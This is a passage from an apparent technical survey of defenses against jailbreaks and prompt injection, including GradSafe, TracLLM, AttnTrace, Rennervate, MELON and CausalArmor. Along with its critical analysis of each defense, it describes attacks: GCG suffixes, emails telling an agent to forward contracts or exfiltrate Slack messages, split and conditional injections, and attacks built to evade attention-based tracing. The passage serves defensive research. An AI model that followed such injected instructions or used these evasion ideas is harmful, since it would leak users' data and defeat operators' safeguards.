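which can be positive or negative. Ranking tokens by this product instead of by the gradient's length would show which ones to shrink. The problem evidently doesn't ruin the defense in practice, perhaps because weakening "phishing" also makes the model less likely to write about phishing.

A model may follow an instruction injected into an email without producing any agreeable phrase, so the score suits jailbreaks better. *Token Highlighter*'s formula can still be useful against other threats. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) adapts it to find answers that an attacker has planted in documents a model retrieves.

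### GradSafe

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to classify a whole prompt instead of scoring its words. It computes the gradients with respect to the model's weights, so they describe how training the model to reply "Sure" to the prompt would change those weights. If the model has learned to refuse the prompt, this change would partly undo its safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected different unsafe prompts to produce similar gradients in some of the weights.

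To find those weights, they use only two unsafe prompts and two safe ones, such as a request for a cake recipe. They pair each prompt with the reply "Sure", compute the gradient, and cut it into about 2.5 million slices, one for each row and column of Llama 2's weight matrices. For each slice, the average of the two unsafe gradients serves as a reference *r*. They compare each prompt's slice *g* with the reference by cosine similarity,

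cos(*g*, *r*) = *g* · *r* / (‖*g*‖ ‖*r*‖)

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They keep a slice if the unsafe prompts' average similarity exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. For example, they would keep a slice with averages of 0.9 and −0.3 but drop one with 0.9 and 0.4. About 200,000 slices remain. The detector flags a new prompt if its average similarity over these slices is above 0.25.

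On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and 75% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard caught 40% with about the same share of correct flags, although Meta had fine-tuned it on some 10,000 examples. On XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a cautious model might refuse, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its precision there implies that it also flagged about 32 of the safe prompts, or 13%.

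XSTest's unsafe prompts are short, plain requests. Chen and colleagues later tested GradSafe on deliberate jailbreaks with six models. Its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for AutoDAN and from 0.74 to 0.96 for the hand-written jailbreaks that had defeated the perplexity filter.

GradSafe depends on the safety training of the model that computes the gradients. Xie and colleagues measured its performance on XSTest by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1 and random flagging would score about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936 with the safety-trained Llama 2, but 0.574 with the version that had not yet received this training. The score also depends on the reply paired with each prompt. "I'm sorry" worked almost as well as "Sure", but with "I" the score fell to 0.687.

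### When the first token is uninformative

The poor result for "I" makes sense because both refusals and helpful answers can begin with that word. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a closely related problem in models that take images as input. These models convert an image into tokens and process them together with the user's text. An attacker can change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still make the model give a reply the attacker chose, such as an invitation to download a file from a malicious site.

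In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues blanked out a short run of image tokens at a time. Blanking most positions made little difference, but blanking certain narrow stretches stopped the attack. A defense therefore only needs to find those few tokens. A natural score would be the gradient of the log-probability of the whole hostile reply, but it is slow to compute. A common shortcut uses only the first token of the reply.

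This shortcut fails if the hostile reply begins with the token that the model would have produced anyway. Suppose the normal reply to a photograph is "I can see a bridge" and the hostile one is "I recommend this download". The image tokens that cause "recommend" may have almost no effect on "I". The mathematics is easiest to see with only two possible tokens. If the model gives the first one probability *p*, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities, then

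∇ log *p* = (1 − *p*)(∇*z*₁ − ∇*z*₂)

The factor in front falls from 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.001 at *p* = 0.999, where the gradient almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the model is nearly certain of its first token, the gradient for the altered image equals the gradient for the clean image plus an error at most on the order of the alteration's size. Ranking tokens by this gradient therefore mostly reflects how the model processes the clean image.

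Their remedy is to measure the hidden state instead. Let *h*₁ be the vector in the model's last hidden layer from which it predicts the first token. The score of an image token with embedding *eⱼ* is

*sⱼ* = ‖∇‖*h*₁‖‖

where the gradient is with respect to *eⱼ*. The inner norm is the length of the hidden vector, and the outer norm measures how strongly the image token affects that length. The vector can change even if the probability of the first token hardly does. The software sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero and lets the model answer.

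The paper presents a second theorem, under which this score ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient of the whole hostile reply, up to a small error. The theorem relies on strong assumptions. One is that the direction in which *h*₁ would have to move to change the rest of the reply is roughly the direction of *h*₁ itself, and the paper gives no independent reason for this. Another is that the image affects later tokens mainly through *h*₁. But in a standard transformer, later positions can draw on the image tokens directly and do not use the last layer's output at earlier positions. The theorem is better understood as a motivation for the score than as a guarantee about real models.

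In experiments, the hidden-state score improved on the first-token score by less than the theory suggests. When the hostile and normal replies began with different tokens, either score reduced attack success to 0.9%. When they began with the same token, attacks succeeded 31% of the time with the first-token score and 25% with the hidden-state score. On JPS, a jailbreak that uses both an image and text to steer the start of the reply, the success rate was 98% without a defense, 32% with the first-token score and 20% with the hidden-state score. So the first-token score still contained some useful information, and the hidden-state score missed many attacks.

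Blanking the tokens also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, from 62.3 to 56.8, although the paper's main text describes virtually no loss. An attacker who knows the defense can optimize the image so that the attack still works after the tokens are blanked. In one setting this raised the attack's success rate from about 1% to 19%, compared with 83% for the undefended model.

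Scores computed inside a model also depend on the layer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the token positions that most affect whether a text model refuses. In early layers, these were mostly in the user's request. By the middle layers, many were in the tokens that follow the request, and punctuation mattered more than words. A defender who ranked positions in a middle layer might therefore select the developer's template, which contains information from the request but did not cause the attack. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by measuring the effect of the original image tokens on the hidden state.

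### Explain-Delete-Defend

In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025) try to replace erase-and-check's long series of checks with one attribution and one deletion. The study is small and appeared in a minor venue, a joint proceedings volume for nine computing conferences. The attacks are GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, added to harmful requests from AdvBench.

Djema and colleagues' Method A uses the DistilBERT filter from Kumar and colleagues. After the filter's first run, the software scores how much each token contributes to a verdict of "safe", deletes the highest-scoring tokens and runs the filter again. If the filter flags the shortened text, the software rejects the prompt. Djema and colleagues estimate Shapley values with SHAP, a widely used method for explaining models, and compare it with feature ablation.

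Method A caught about 75% of the attacks with the longest suffixes when it used SHAP and deleted more than half of the tokens. With feature ablation, it caught at most about 30%. When it deleted only 15% to 25% of the tokens, detection with SHAP fell below 40% for suffixes of eight tokens or more. RandEC, the randomized version of erase-and-check, caught more than 90%. Djema and colleagues recommend Method A only when speed matters most and attacks are likely to be shorter than ten tokens.

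Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. If a harmful request has 15 tokens, a 20-token suffix makes up 57% of the prompt. Deleting a quarter of the 35 tokens removes nine at most, so even a perfect ranking leaves at least 11 suffix tokens. Deleting 55%, rounded up, removes 20 tokens, enough to cover the whole suffix. But a defender doesn't know the suffix's length in advance, and deleting too much can remove the harmful request itself. Detection began to decline again above 65% deletion, and the best percentage shifted by about ten points with a different filter.

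Method B, which has no filter, computes SHAP scores on Vicuna itself, deletes the highest-scoring tokens and has Vicuna answer the rest of the prompt. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the share of harmful answers fell from 100% to 20% when the method deleted 5% of the tokens, and to about 5% when it deleted 20%. The share stayed between 5% and 13% when the method deleted between 15% and 45% of the tokens.

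Deleting 5% of a 35-token prompt removes only two tokens, so these results may be due as much to the fragility of GCG suffixes as to the attribution. A control that deletes the same number of random tokens would separate the two effects, but the study has none for Method B. The judge also counted nonsensical and empty answers as harmless. The study included no benign prompts, so the loss of quality on ordinary questions is unknown, and it could be large if one token in five is missing.

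The paper's evidence that SHAP finds the suffix contains an error. The paper claims that the top 5% of tokens contained all 20 attack tokens on average, which would require a prompt of at least 400 tokens. It also describes the share of attack tokens found as falling when more of the ranking is included, which is impossible. The figures make sense if they measure the share of selected tokens that belonged to the suffix. In that case, the two top-ranked tokens were nearly always from the suffix, which is a good result but a much weaker one.

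The claimed speed is also uncertain. Djema and colleagues count two forward passes per prompt, one before and one after the deletion, and report no times in seconds. This count seems to omit attribution. Their sampling formula requires two forward passes per sample for each token, so ten samples for each of 35 tokens would take 700 passes. Feature ablation would take 36 passes, more than the 21 checks that erase-and-check needs for a suffix of up to 20 tokens. A gradient-based approximation of SHAP could be much faster, but the paper does not describe one.

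### Why attribution-guided deletion has no certificate

Erase-and-check always examines the original request because the attacker's choice of words cannot change which positions it erases. An attribution-based defense examines only one shortened text, and it chooses which tokens to delete using scores computed on the whole prompt, including the attacker's text. Nothing guarantees that the shortened text is the original request, or that the filter will flag it.

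Suppose that, for the five-word prompt, *F* is now a filter's safety score, and the filter blocks any text that scores below zero. It would block "Draft phishing email", which scores −1. The attacker adds "fictional, hypothetical", which raises the score to 7. The defender deletes the two words with the highest Shapley values, which would remove the whole addition if the attacker's words ranked highest. But "email" ranks first, with a value of 5, so the defender deletes it and only one of the attacker's words. The remaining text, either "Draft phishing fictional" or "Draft phishing hypothetical", scores 2 and passes.

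Feature ablation and gradients fail here as well. They also rank "email" first and score the attacker's two words zero, so at least one of those words survives. Erase-and-check with a limit of two words would remove the last word, then the last two, and block the prompt at that point.

Djema and colleagues nevertheless say that Method B produces a certificate limited only by the fidelity of the explanation. They prove no bound on that fidelity, and an attacker has good reason to look for prompts where it is poor. They also suggest combining attribution with a few random checks from erase-and-check to recover a minimal guarantee. This would work, but the guarantee would come entirely from the random checks. If the software picked 6 of the 21 shortened texts at random, it would include the original request 6/21 of the time, so the certified detection rate would be only about 29% even with a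 perfect filter.

### Access to the model

Token Highlighter and the image defense need white-box access to the protected model because they compute gradients and change embeddings directly. GradSafe also needs gradients, but only from the model used for detection. Xie and colleagues could not run it on GPT-4's weights, but a company could run it on an open model such as Llama 2 and pass the approved prompts to GPT-4. The gradients would then reflect what Llama 2 has learned to refuse, which may differ from what GPT-4 refuses.

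Method A needs no access to the protected model because it scores and deletes tokens with a separate filter. Method B needs a numerical score from the protected model for each altered prompt. An API that returns the probability of a chosen reply would be enough to compute sampled Shapley values or feature ablation scores, but not gradients. If the API returned only text, a defender would have to estimate each probability by generating many answers, which would multiply an already large number of runs.

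## Tracing an answer back to injected passages

Scoring every word becomes slow and noisy when the prompt contains a whole inbox or a long document. Context traceback instead scores whole passages, starting with an answer that someone already knows is bad and looking for the passages that led to it. Suppose the email assistant's summary describes a fraudulent invoice as urgent. There is no tool call to check, but the company's security team can still ask which of the fifty messages led to that claim.

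The responsible passage does not have to come from an attacker. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the suggestion by Google's AI search to add glue to pizza sauce, which was based on a joke from Reddit.

### When two scores disagree

One simple score for a passage is the probability that the model gives the bad answer when it reads only that passage. Another is the leave-one-out score, which in traceback papers is usually the difference between probabilities rather than between their logarithms.

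Suppose the stranger sends two messages, each with the same instruction to call the invoice urgent. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the model calls it urgent with probability 0.60 if it reads both messages, 0.59 if it reads only one, and 0 if it reads neither. Removing one message lowers the probability by only 0.01, so leave-one-out fails to flag either one.

The stranger could also split the attack across two messages, one saying that any invoice marked 7K is urgent and the other an invoice marked 7K. Together they give a probability of 0.60, but either one alone gives only 0.01. Leave-one-out now finds both messages, while scoring each passage alone finds neither.

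| Attack | Passage alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same instruction in both messages | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Instruction split between them | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Shapley values handle both cases but are slow to compute for long texts. Computing them with 20 sampled orderings took over an hour per answer on stories of about 18,000 words.

### TracLLM

TracLLM reduces this computation by searching through groups of passages. Suppose a document has 200 passages and the defender wants the five most responsible ones. The software splits the document into eight groups of 25 and estimates a Shapley value for each group, treating it as a single passage. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, cuts each in half, scores the halves and again keeps the best five. After six rounds, only single passages remain. The software scores at most 58 groups instead of 200 passages.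 The model reads at most ten groups per run, and the groups get smaller every round.

Wang, Zou and colleagues also change how TracLLM combines the scores. An ordinary Shapley value averages a passage's effect over all the sampled orders. This dilutes the effect of each message in the split attack, which is large only when the other message is already present. TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of the effects, which would raise each message's score from 0.30 to 0.59. This usually helped only slightly, though in one test it raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

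The software then repeats the search with the two simpler scores and gives each passage its highest score across the three methods. A passage can therefore rank highly whether it works alone or only in combination with others.

### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these repeated runs with the model's attention weights. It feeds the prompt and the bad answer through the model and records the attention weight from each answer token to each context token. It then averages these weights over all layers, attention heads (the parallel units that compute them) and answer tokens.

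Averaging again over every token in a passage gives a mediocre score, because most of the attention goes to a few tokens, often punctuation such as periods. The researchers suspect the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

The other difficulty is a version of the redundancy problem. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so two passages with the same instruction have to share them. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest weight that any of *m* such tokens can receive:

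*α*ₘₐₓ ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*e*^(−*c*√*m*))

Here *c* is larger when the model represents the tokens more differently. If the representations are identical, *c* is zero and no token can receive more than 1/*m*. But if *c* is 1, the limit is 0.80 for two tokens, 0.70 for five and 0.82 for twenty, so the limit falls steadily as tokens are added only when they are very similar. The experiments are more convincing, because the largest weight did fall as the researchers added more malicious texts while keeping the total length fixed.

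Their remedy is to score 30 random subsets of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and average the results. If two of fifty messages carry the same instruction, a subset that contains one of them leaves out the other 61% of the time, and the remaining copy does not have to share the attention. (The published formula divides every passage's total by 30 instead of by the number of subsets that contained it. A passage that happens to land in 15 subsets therefore has an advantage over one that lands in the expected 12.)

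### Accuracy and time

Overlapping teams developed the two methods and used the same six tests. In three tests, the model answers a question about a long document. The researchers inserted the same malicious instruction at five random points in the document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. The software cuts the document into 100-word passages. In the other three tests, the model answers from 50 short texts retrieved from a database of millions, where an attacker has planted five texts supporting a false answer.

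The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with every method selecting five passages. The first number in each cell is precision, the share of the selected passages that are malicious. The second is recall, the share of the malicious passages that the method selects. The times are averages per answer on A100 GPUs.

| Test set | Context | Passage alone | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 11,214 words | 0.94 / 0.77, 4 s | 0.94 / 0.77, 404 s | 0.99 / 0.81, 22 s |
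| NarrativeQA (stories) | 18,409 words | 0.95 / 0.83, 5 s | 0.96 / 0.84, 645 s | 0.96 / 0.85, 44 s |
| QMSum (meetings) | 10,614 words | 0.98 / 0.77, 4 s | 0.98 / 0.77, 359 s | 0.99 / 0.78, 19 s |
| NQ | 50 texts | 0.87 / 0.87, 2 s | 0.89 / 0.89, 144 s | 0.96 / 0.96, 9 s |
| HotpotQA | 50 texts | 0.77 / 0.77, 2 s | 0.80 / 0.80, 135 s | 0.95 / 0.95, 8 s |
| MS-MARCO | 50 texts | 0.75 / 0.76, 2 s | 0.78 / 0.79, 96 s | 0.89 / 0.89, 6 s |

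Recall on the long documents is lower than precision because some injected instructions are split across two passages. Judging from the MuSiQue figures, each document has about six malicious passages, so a method that returns five can't achieve a recall much above 0.82. AttnTrace is very close to this limit. Leave-one-out has a precision of only 0.17 to 0.21 on these documents, as expected from the redundancy problem when there are five copies of the same instruction.

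On the long documents, scoring each passage alone was almost exactly as accurate as TracLLM and about a hundred times faster. The test favors this method because every injected instruction works by itself. Wang, Zou and colleagues therefore also tried split attacks on GPT-4o-mini, where one text gives Bob's favorite phrase and another tells the model to output it. Scoring passages alone found 14% of the malicious passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. In the follow-up study, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98%, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389.

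Both methods return five passages regardless of how many were injected. When the researchers injected the instruction only once, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 but its precision was 0.24, so about four of the five passages it returned did not contain the instruction. It would also return five passages if the model had simply made a mistake. Wang, Zou and colleagues propose computing the probability of the answer without any context, since a high value would suggest that the answer came from the model's own knowledge.

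An operator can check a trace by deleting the passages it identified and running the model again. With three injected instructions, deleting the five passages TracLLM identified reduced attack success on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%, and deleting those AttnTrace identified reduced it to 1%. If the bad answer persists, the operator can trace it again in the remaining text. With ten injected instructions, TracLLM needed about two rounds on average.

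### Attempts to disturb the attribution

Asking the model which passages it used takes less computation, but an attacker can instruct it not to cite the planted ones. With GPT-4o on NQ, this method had a precision of 0.88, which fell to 0.50 when Wang, Zou and colleagues added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts.

The TracLLM paper tests 13 existing attacks, but none optimized against TracLLM itself. It also proves a guarantee for two idealized cases, in which the bad answer appears exactly when all passages in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. In both cases, groups containing at least one of these passages have a positive Shapley value, and all other groups have a value of zero. The search therefore never discards any of these passages, provided the set contains no more passages than the number of groups the software keeps. The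 proof requires exact Shapley values, but the software estimates them from 20 orderings of the groups.

The stranger could exploit the first case by writing an instruction that takes effect only if the inbox also contains ten particular newsletters. The bad answer would then depend on eleven messages with equal Shapley values, and a search that keeps five might drop the stranger's. TracLLM would correctly identify newsletters that were necessary for the answer, but this would not help anyone find the attacker. The attack would work only if the model reliably followed such a complicated condition.

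Wang, Geng and colleagues designed an attack against AttnTrace, using GCG to find text that produced the target answer while receiving as little attention as possible. They made the defender use a single layer so that the attacker had less to control. On NQ, the attack produced the wrong answer in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first every time.

This is good evidence, though the attacker minimized the average attention over all tokens of the malicious text, while AttnTrace scores only the five tokens with the highest attention. An attack tailored more closely to the defense would lower the attention on those five, or try to draw attention to an innocent passage. Splitting an instruction into four parts was somewhat more effective. When AttnTrace named five passages, recall was between 0.77 and 0.87, and precision between 0.78 and 0.84.

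### Whether attention shows cause

An attention weight shows how much one position draws on another, but not what information it draws or whether that information affects the answer. An attention head multiplies a vector from each position by that position's weight, then sums the results. A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing, and later layers can discard what the head outputs. After a few layers, each position also contains information from earlier text, so a period that receives a lot of attention may be passing on information from a sentence in another passage.

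Wang, Geng and colleagues support their use of attention with two papers from 2019, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* and Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation*, whose titles suggest that researchers already disagreed about whether attention explains a model's output. Experiments by Wang, Geng and colleagues show that the best way to read the weights depends on the task. AT2, which learns how much importance to give each attention head, was more precise than plain averaging on MuSiQue (0.87 against 0.77) but less precise on NQ (0.66 against 0.87).

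A more basic problem is that a high attention score may not show that a passage caused the answer. GPT-5's attention weights are not public, so the researchers gave its answers to Llama and used Llama's attention instead. Precision and recall were 0.68 and 0.92, almost the same as for Llama's own answers. But Llama's attention can't have caused anything GPT-5 wrote. At least in this setting, a high score means that the passage is relevant to the answer according to another model's attention, and an honest passage that makes the same claim could also score high.

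The deletion tests provide causal evidence because they measure what happens when the input changes. Attack success against GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero after the researchers removed the five passages AttnTrace had flagged. Removing all five was enough to stop the attack, but this doesn't show that each one contributed. To find out which did, an operator can use attention to find suspect passages quickly, then delete them one at a time and in combination. Five passages allow only 31 possible deletions, few enough to test them all.

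### What forensics is worth to an operator

TracLLM and AttnTrace are forensic tools, used after someone notices a successful attack. They can identify the sender, so that the security team can block the address and look for other messages from it, but they can't recall a contract that has already left the company or undo the payment of a false invoice. They are probably most useful with a shared database, where removing one planted document protects everyone whose questions would have retrieved it.

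Forensics also avoids much of the false alarm problem, because a traceback tool runs only when an answer is already known to be bad. If the tool lists a few harmless passages by mistake, someone spends a few minutes reading them, and it hardly matters if the analysis also takes a few minutes. But an attack that nobody notices is never traced. In one demonstration, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word academic paper and find the hidden instruction that had made GPT-4o-mini write a glowing review. Someone had to suspect the review before running that search.

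Attribution can also help a detector before anyone complains. In one test, DataSentinel, the known-answer detector, flagged every long document, including the clean ones. When Wang, Geng and colleagues gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks. The assistant would have to hold back its answer while this ran, and even 20 seconds is a long wait for someone using it interactively.

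### Rennervate

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a defense designed to remove the injection before the user receives an answer. Rennervate lets the model begin a response and records the attention from the first 32 response tokens to each token of the outside text. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 32,768 numbers per input token. A trained network with under a million parameters learns which heads and response tokens are most informative and estimates whether each input token belongs to an injection.

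The software averages these estimates over five neighboring tokens to remove isolated errors. If more than five tokens in a row still look injected, it reports an attack and deletes the suspicious tokens, and the model answers from the remaining text. The network only has to learn a pattern that separates injections from ordinary text, without establishing that attention caused anything. Like other trained detectors, it may be unreliable on attacks unlike its training data.

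The defender needs white-box access to read the attention weights but doesn't change the protected model. For people who rent a model, Zhong and colleagues suggest screening the text with a small open model first. The attention would then come from a different model from the one answering the user.

Rennervate was trained and tested on its developers' own collection of injections, most of which are simple questions with known answers, such as what the first month of the year is. On five open models, attacks succeeded between 61% and 86% of the time without a defense and at most 0.2% with Rennervate. It wrongly flagged 0.5% to 2.4% of clean texts. On Llama 2, it did about as well as StruQ, which requires fine-tuning the model.

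The results were less consistent on five combinations of tasks that were not in the training data. Attack success usually fell below 5%, but in one combination it remained at 24% on Llama 3, where the detector missed 35% of the injections.

Cleaning the text also damaged answers to the user's real request. An AI grader compared answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on the text before the injection, so equal quality would score 50%. The scores were 44% to 47% on the original collection. On the new combinations, 17 of the 25 scores were below 40%, although Zhong and colleagues describe the scores there as generally close to 50%. They ranged from 2% to 17% when the user's task was correcting grammar.

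This is probably because these injections included material for the attacker's task, such as a pair of sentences to compare, and the software often deleted the instruction but left some of the material. Grammar correction is also particularly sensitive to wrongly deleted words. When the researchers injected only instructions, the grammar scores rose by more than ten points but remained around 20%. A leftover sentence or a missing word would matter less in a summary of an inbox, unless the missing word reversed the meaning of a sentence, as a missing "not" would.

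Zhong and colleagues also tested attacks that search for a successful injection. PAIR and its extension TAP succeeded at least 94% of the time without Rennervate and at most 2% of the time with it on four of the models. On Llama 3, PAIR still succeeded 19% of the time and TAP 9%. A version of GCG that used the detector's gradients to make injected tokens look clean succeeded at most 5% of the time on Llama 2. This attacker had full access to the defense but ran only 500 rounds of optimization, and a determined attacker could run more.

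### Changing how the model stores the text

As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for each token at every layer in a key-value cache, which attention uses to process later tokens. CachePrune, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, attributes the model's tendency to follow instructions in outside text to particular neurons in this cache and prunes those neurons. The model can still use the text as information but should no longer follow instructions in it. Because CachePrune doesn't delete text, it could avoid the kind of damage that Rennervate does to grammar correction. It requires control over the cache, which customers of an ordinary API don't have.

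Russinovich (2026) notes in *CounterSteer* that CachePrune needs an attribution stage and was not evaluated in an agent setting against attackers who adapt to the defense. His own method finds in advance a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to treating text as an instruction, so it does not need attribution for individual requests. As the model reads a tool's result, the method subtracts this direction from the activations at every token. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate across five open models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept at least 93% of their benign utility, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the altered text.

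CounterSteer also includes a causal test, which attention scores lack. Before using a direction, Russinovich checks that subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and that adding it makes the model follow more. One model already followed every injection, so he could test only the subtraction. Two other directions distinguished attacks from harmless text very well, but changing them did not change the model's behavior.

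The method is weaker when the attacker changes only a detail of an action the user requested, such as the recipient of the summary. Russinovich could not detect the choice of recipient in the activations he examined from before the model began writing. It became detectable only as the model wrote the address into the tool call.

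## Testing what caused an agent's tool call

An agent needs a tool call to take a harmful action, so a defender can hold the call back and test what it depends on. The defender then doesn't have to recognize an injection by its wording. In one example from He and colleagues, the attacker claimed that after adding a new colleague to Slack, the agent had to follow company protocol by collecting the messages from every channel and sending them to an outside address for an "audit framework". This text got past PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections. It has none of the phrases that usually give an injection away, and genuine company rules often read much like it. It is easier to see that nothing the user wanted explains sending the messages anywhere than to identify the injection from its wording.

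### Running the agent without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, run the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still makes the same call. They reason that a successful injection makes the agent's next action depend almost entirely on outside text:

Pr(action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ Pr(action | tool results)

In normal use, the left side is much larger, because the agent has little reason to act without the request.

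Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a contract. In the second run, the model receives the fifty messages without the user's request or any record of what the agent has done. If the model again tries to forward the contract to the stranger's address, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON reports an attack.

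Deleting the user's request worked poorly because the model, given only tool results, sometimes treated them as examples to continue and made arbitrary calls. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools, merge the tool results into one text, and add two sample conversations that show the model how to respond.

The two runs may also follow the injection at different times. The real agent may finish the summary first, whereas the second run has no other task and follows the injection at once. MELON therefore keeps every tool call from the second run and compares each new call by the real agent with all of them. It converts the calls to vectors and reports an attack if the cosine similarity of any pair exceeds a threshold. It ignores the text around the calls, which can differ between the runs even when the calls are the same.

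An injection that works on a model with no other task may fail on an agent that is working on the user's task. Reporting an attack whenever the second run calls a tool would be simpler, but in those cases it would stop legitimate work for no benefit.

A match can occur without an attack. If Dana writes "please send me the notes" and the user says "send Dana the notes she asked for", the agent may send the notes in both runs. An attacker can also avoid a match by making the injection depend on the user's request, for example by telling the agent to forward the contract only if someone has asked for a summary. The second run has no such request, so the agent may not make the call.

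### Comparing the user's request with each outside text

CausalArmor, the defense by Kim and colleagues, measures how much a call depends on the request and how much on each piece of outside text. For a proposed call *Y*, a full prompt *C* and a part *X* of that prompt, the score is

*s*(*X*) = [log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|

This is the leave-one-out score divided by |*Y*|, the number of tokens in the call and any reasoning the model wrote with it. The software flags an outside text when

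*s*(text) > *s*(request) − *τ*

With the default margin of *τ* = 0, it flags a text that supports the call more than the request does.

The table shows three cases with invented probabilities. In each, the call is 20 tokens long and has a probability of 0.6 when the model reads the whole prompt.

| Proposed call | Probability without the request | Probability without the outside text | Score of the request | Score of the outside text | Result at *τ* = 0 |
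|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Forward the contract, as one email instructs | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.320 | Clean the email |
| Send the summary to an address the user typed | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.380 | 0.009 | Allow the call |
| Forward the contract, as an email and a calendar entry both instruct | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.001 | Allow the call |

In the third case, the attack gets through because removing one copy of the instruction leaves the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an injection over several texts to weaken the scores. Their software treats each tool result as one text, so two copies in a single batch of emails would be scored together, but copies in an email and a calendar entry would be scored separately.

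Raising *τ* to 0.01 would catch the third attack, because the limit for outside text would fall from 0.009 to just below zero. The call in the second row would still pass easily. But whenever the request scored this low, the software would flag almost any text that influenced the call even slightly. The request can also score low because the model has misunderstood a harmless task, so Kim and colleagues do not treat a low score alone as a sign of attack.

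Dividing by the call's length makes no difference at *τ* = 0, since it divides both scores by the same number. It matters at other values of *τ*, where a fixed margin would otherwise be stricter for short calls than for long ones, or the reverse.

When the software flags a text, a language model removes the injected instruction. This model also receives the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, so it can look for an instruction that would lead to that call. The software then substitutes a placeholder for the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, because that reasoning may already contain a plan to forward the contract. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Finally, the agent chooses again, and in the published outline of the algorithm, the software carries out the new choice without testing it.

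Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, a test in which a language model reads the conversation and writes injections tailored to it. Attacks on an agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defense and 3.7% with CausalArmor, while benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Tailoring injections this way is a weaker test than searching for text that keeps CausalArmor's scores low.

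The open model that computes the scores for a rented model has to be reasonably large. Scoring models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most injections in attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. An attacker who knows which model computes the scores can practice on a copy of it, so Kim and colleagues advise keeping the choice of model secret or changing it regularly.

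The paper also gives an upper limit on the risk:

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* · *M* · *e*^(−(*β* + *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of steps and *M* is the number of possible malicious actions. *β* is the smallest gap in log-probability between the right action and any malicious one when the prompt contains no outside text. *γ* measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a malicious one. With ten steps, five malicious actions and *β* + *γ* = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With *β* + *γ* = 3, the limit is above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

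The limit follows almost directly from the assumption that, after cleaning, the right action is far more likely than any malicious one. A defender cannot check *γ* for an attack that has not happened. The formula for the limit includes neither the leave-one-out scores nor *τ*. Kim and colleagues describe the guarantee as conditional and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

### Removing the commands but keeping the facts

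Deleting a whole email removes facts as well as instructions, and a legitimate call may need those facts. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, is meant to take away only the text's power to direct the agent. They define the control effect of outside text on a call *c* as

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the agent proposes the call, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability if the text could still supply facts but could not steer the agent. If the probability of forwarding the contract falls from 0.6 to 0.002, the control effect is about 5.7. If the probability of sending the summary to Dana falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the control effect is only about 0.09, so the user's request probably accounts for the call.

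AttriGuard cannot calculate this directly, because nobody can produce perfectly neutral text and many rented models do not return probabilities. Instead, a language model rewrites each new tool result to make it less commanding. The agent's model then runs again with the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten results. Without fixed past actions, the two runs could differ for harmless reasons, such as whether the agent looks up a contact before or after reading a calendar. AttriGuard executes a proposed call only if an equivalent one appears in the second run.

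The rewriting has three levels, each adding to the one before. The first turns command-like structures into sentences, so a record with amount 100 and recipient X becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." The second puts instructions into the third person, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The third weakens reasons for acting, so a statement that the task cannot be completed without paying A becomes a remark that the text describes the payment as relevant. The second level is the default.

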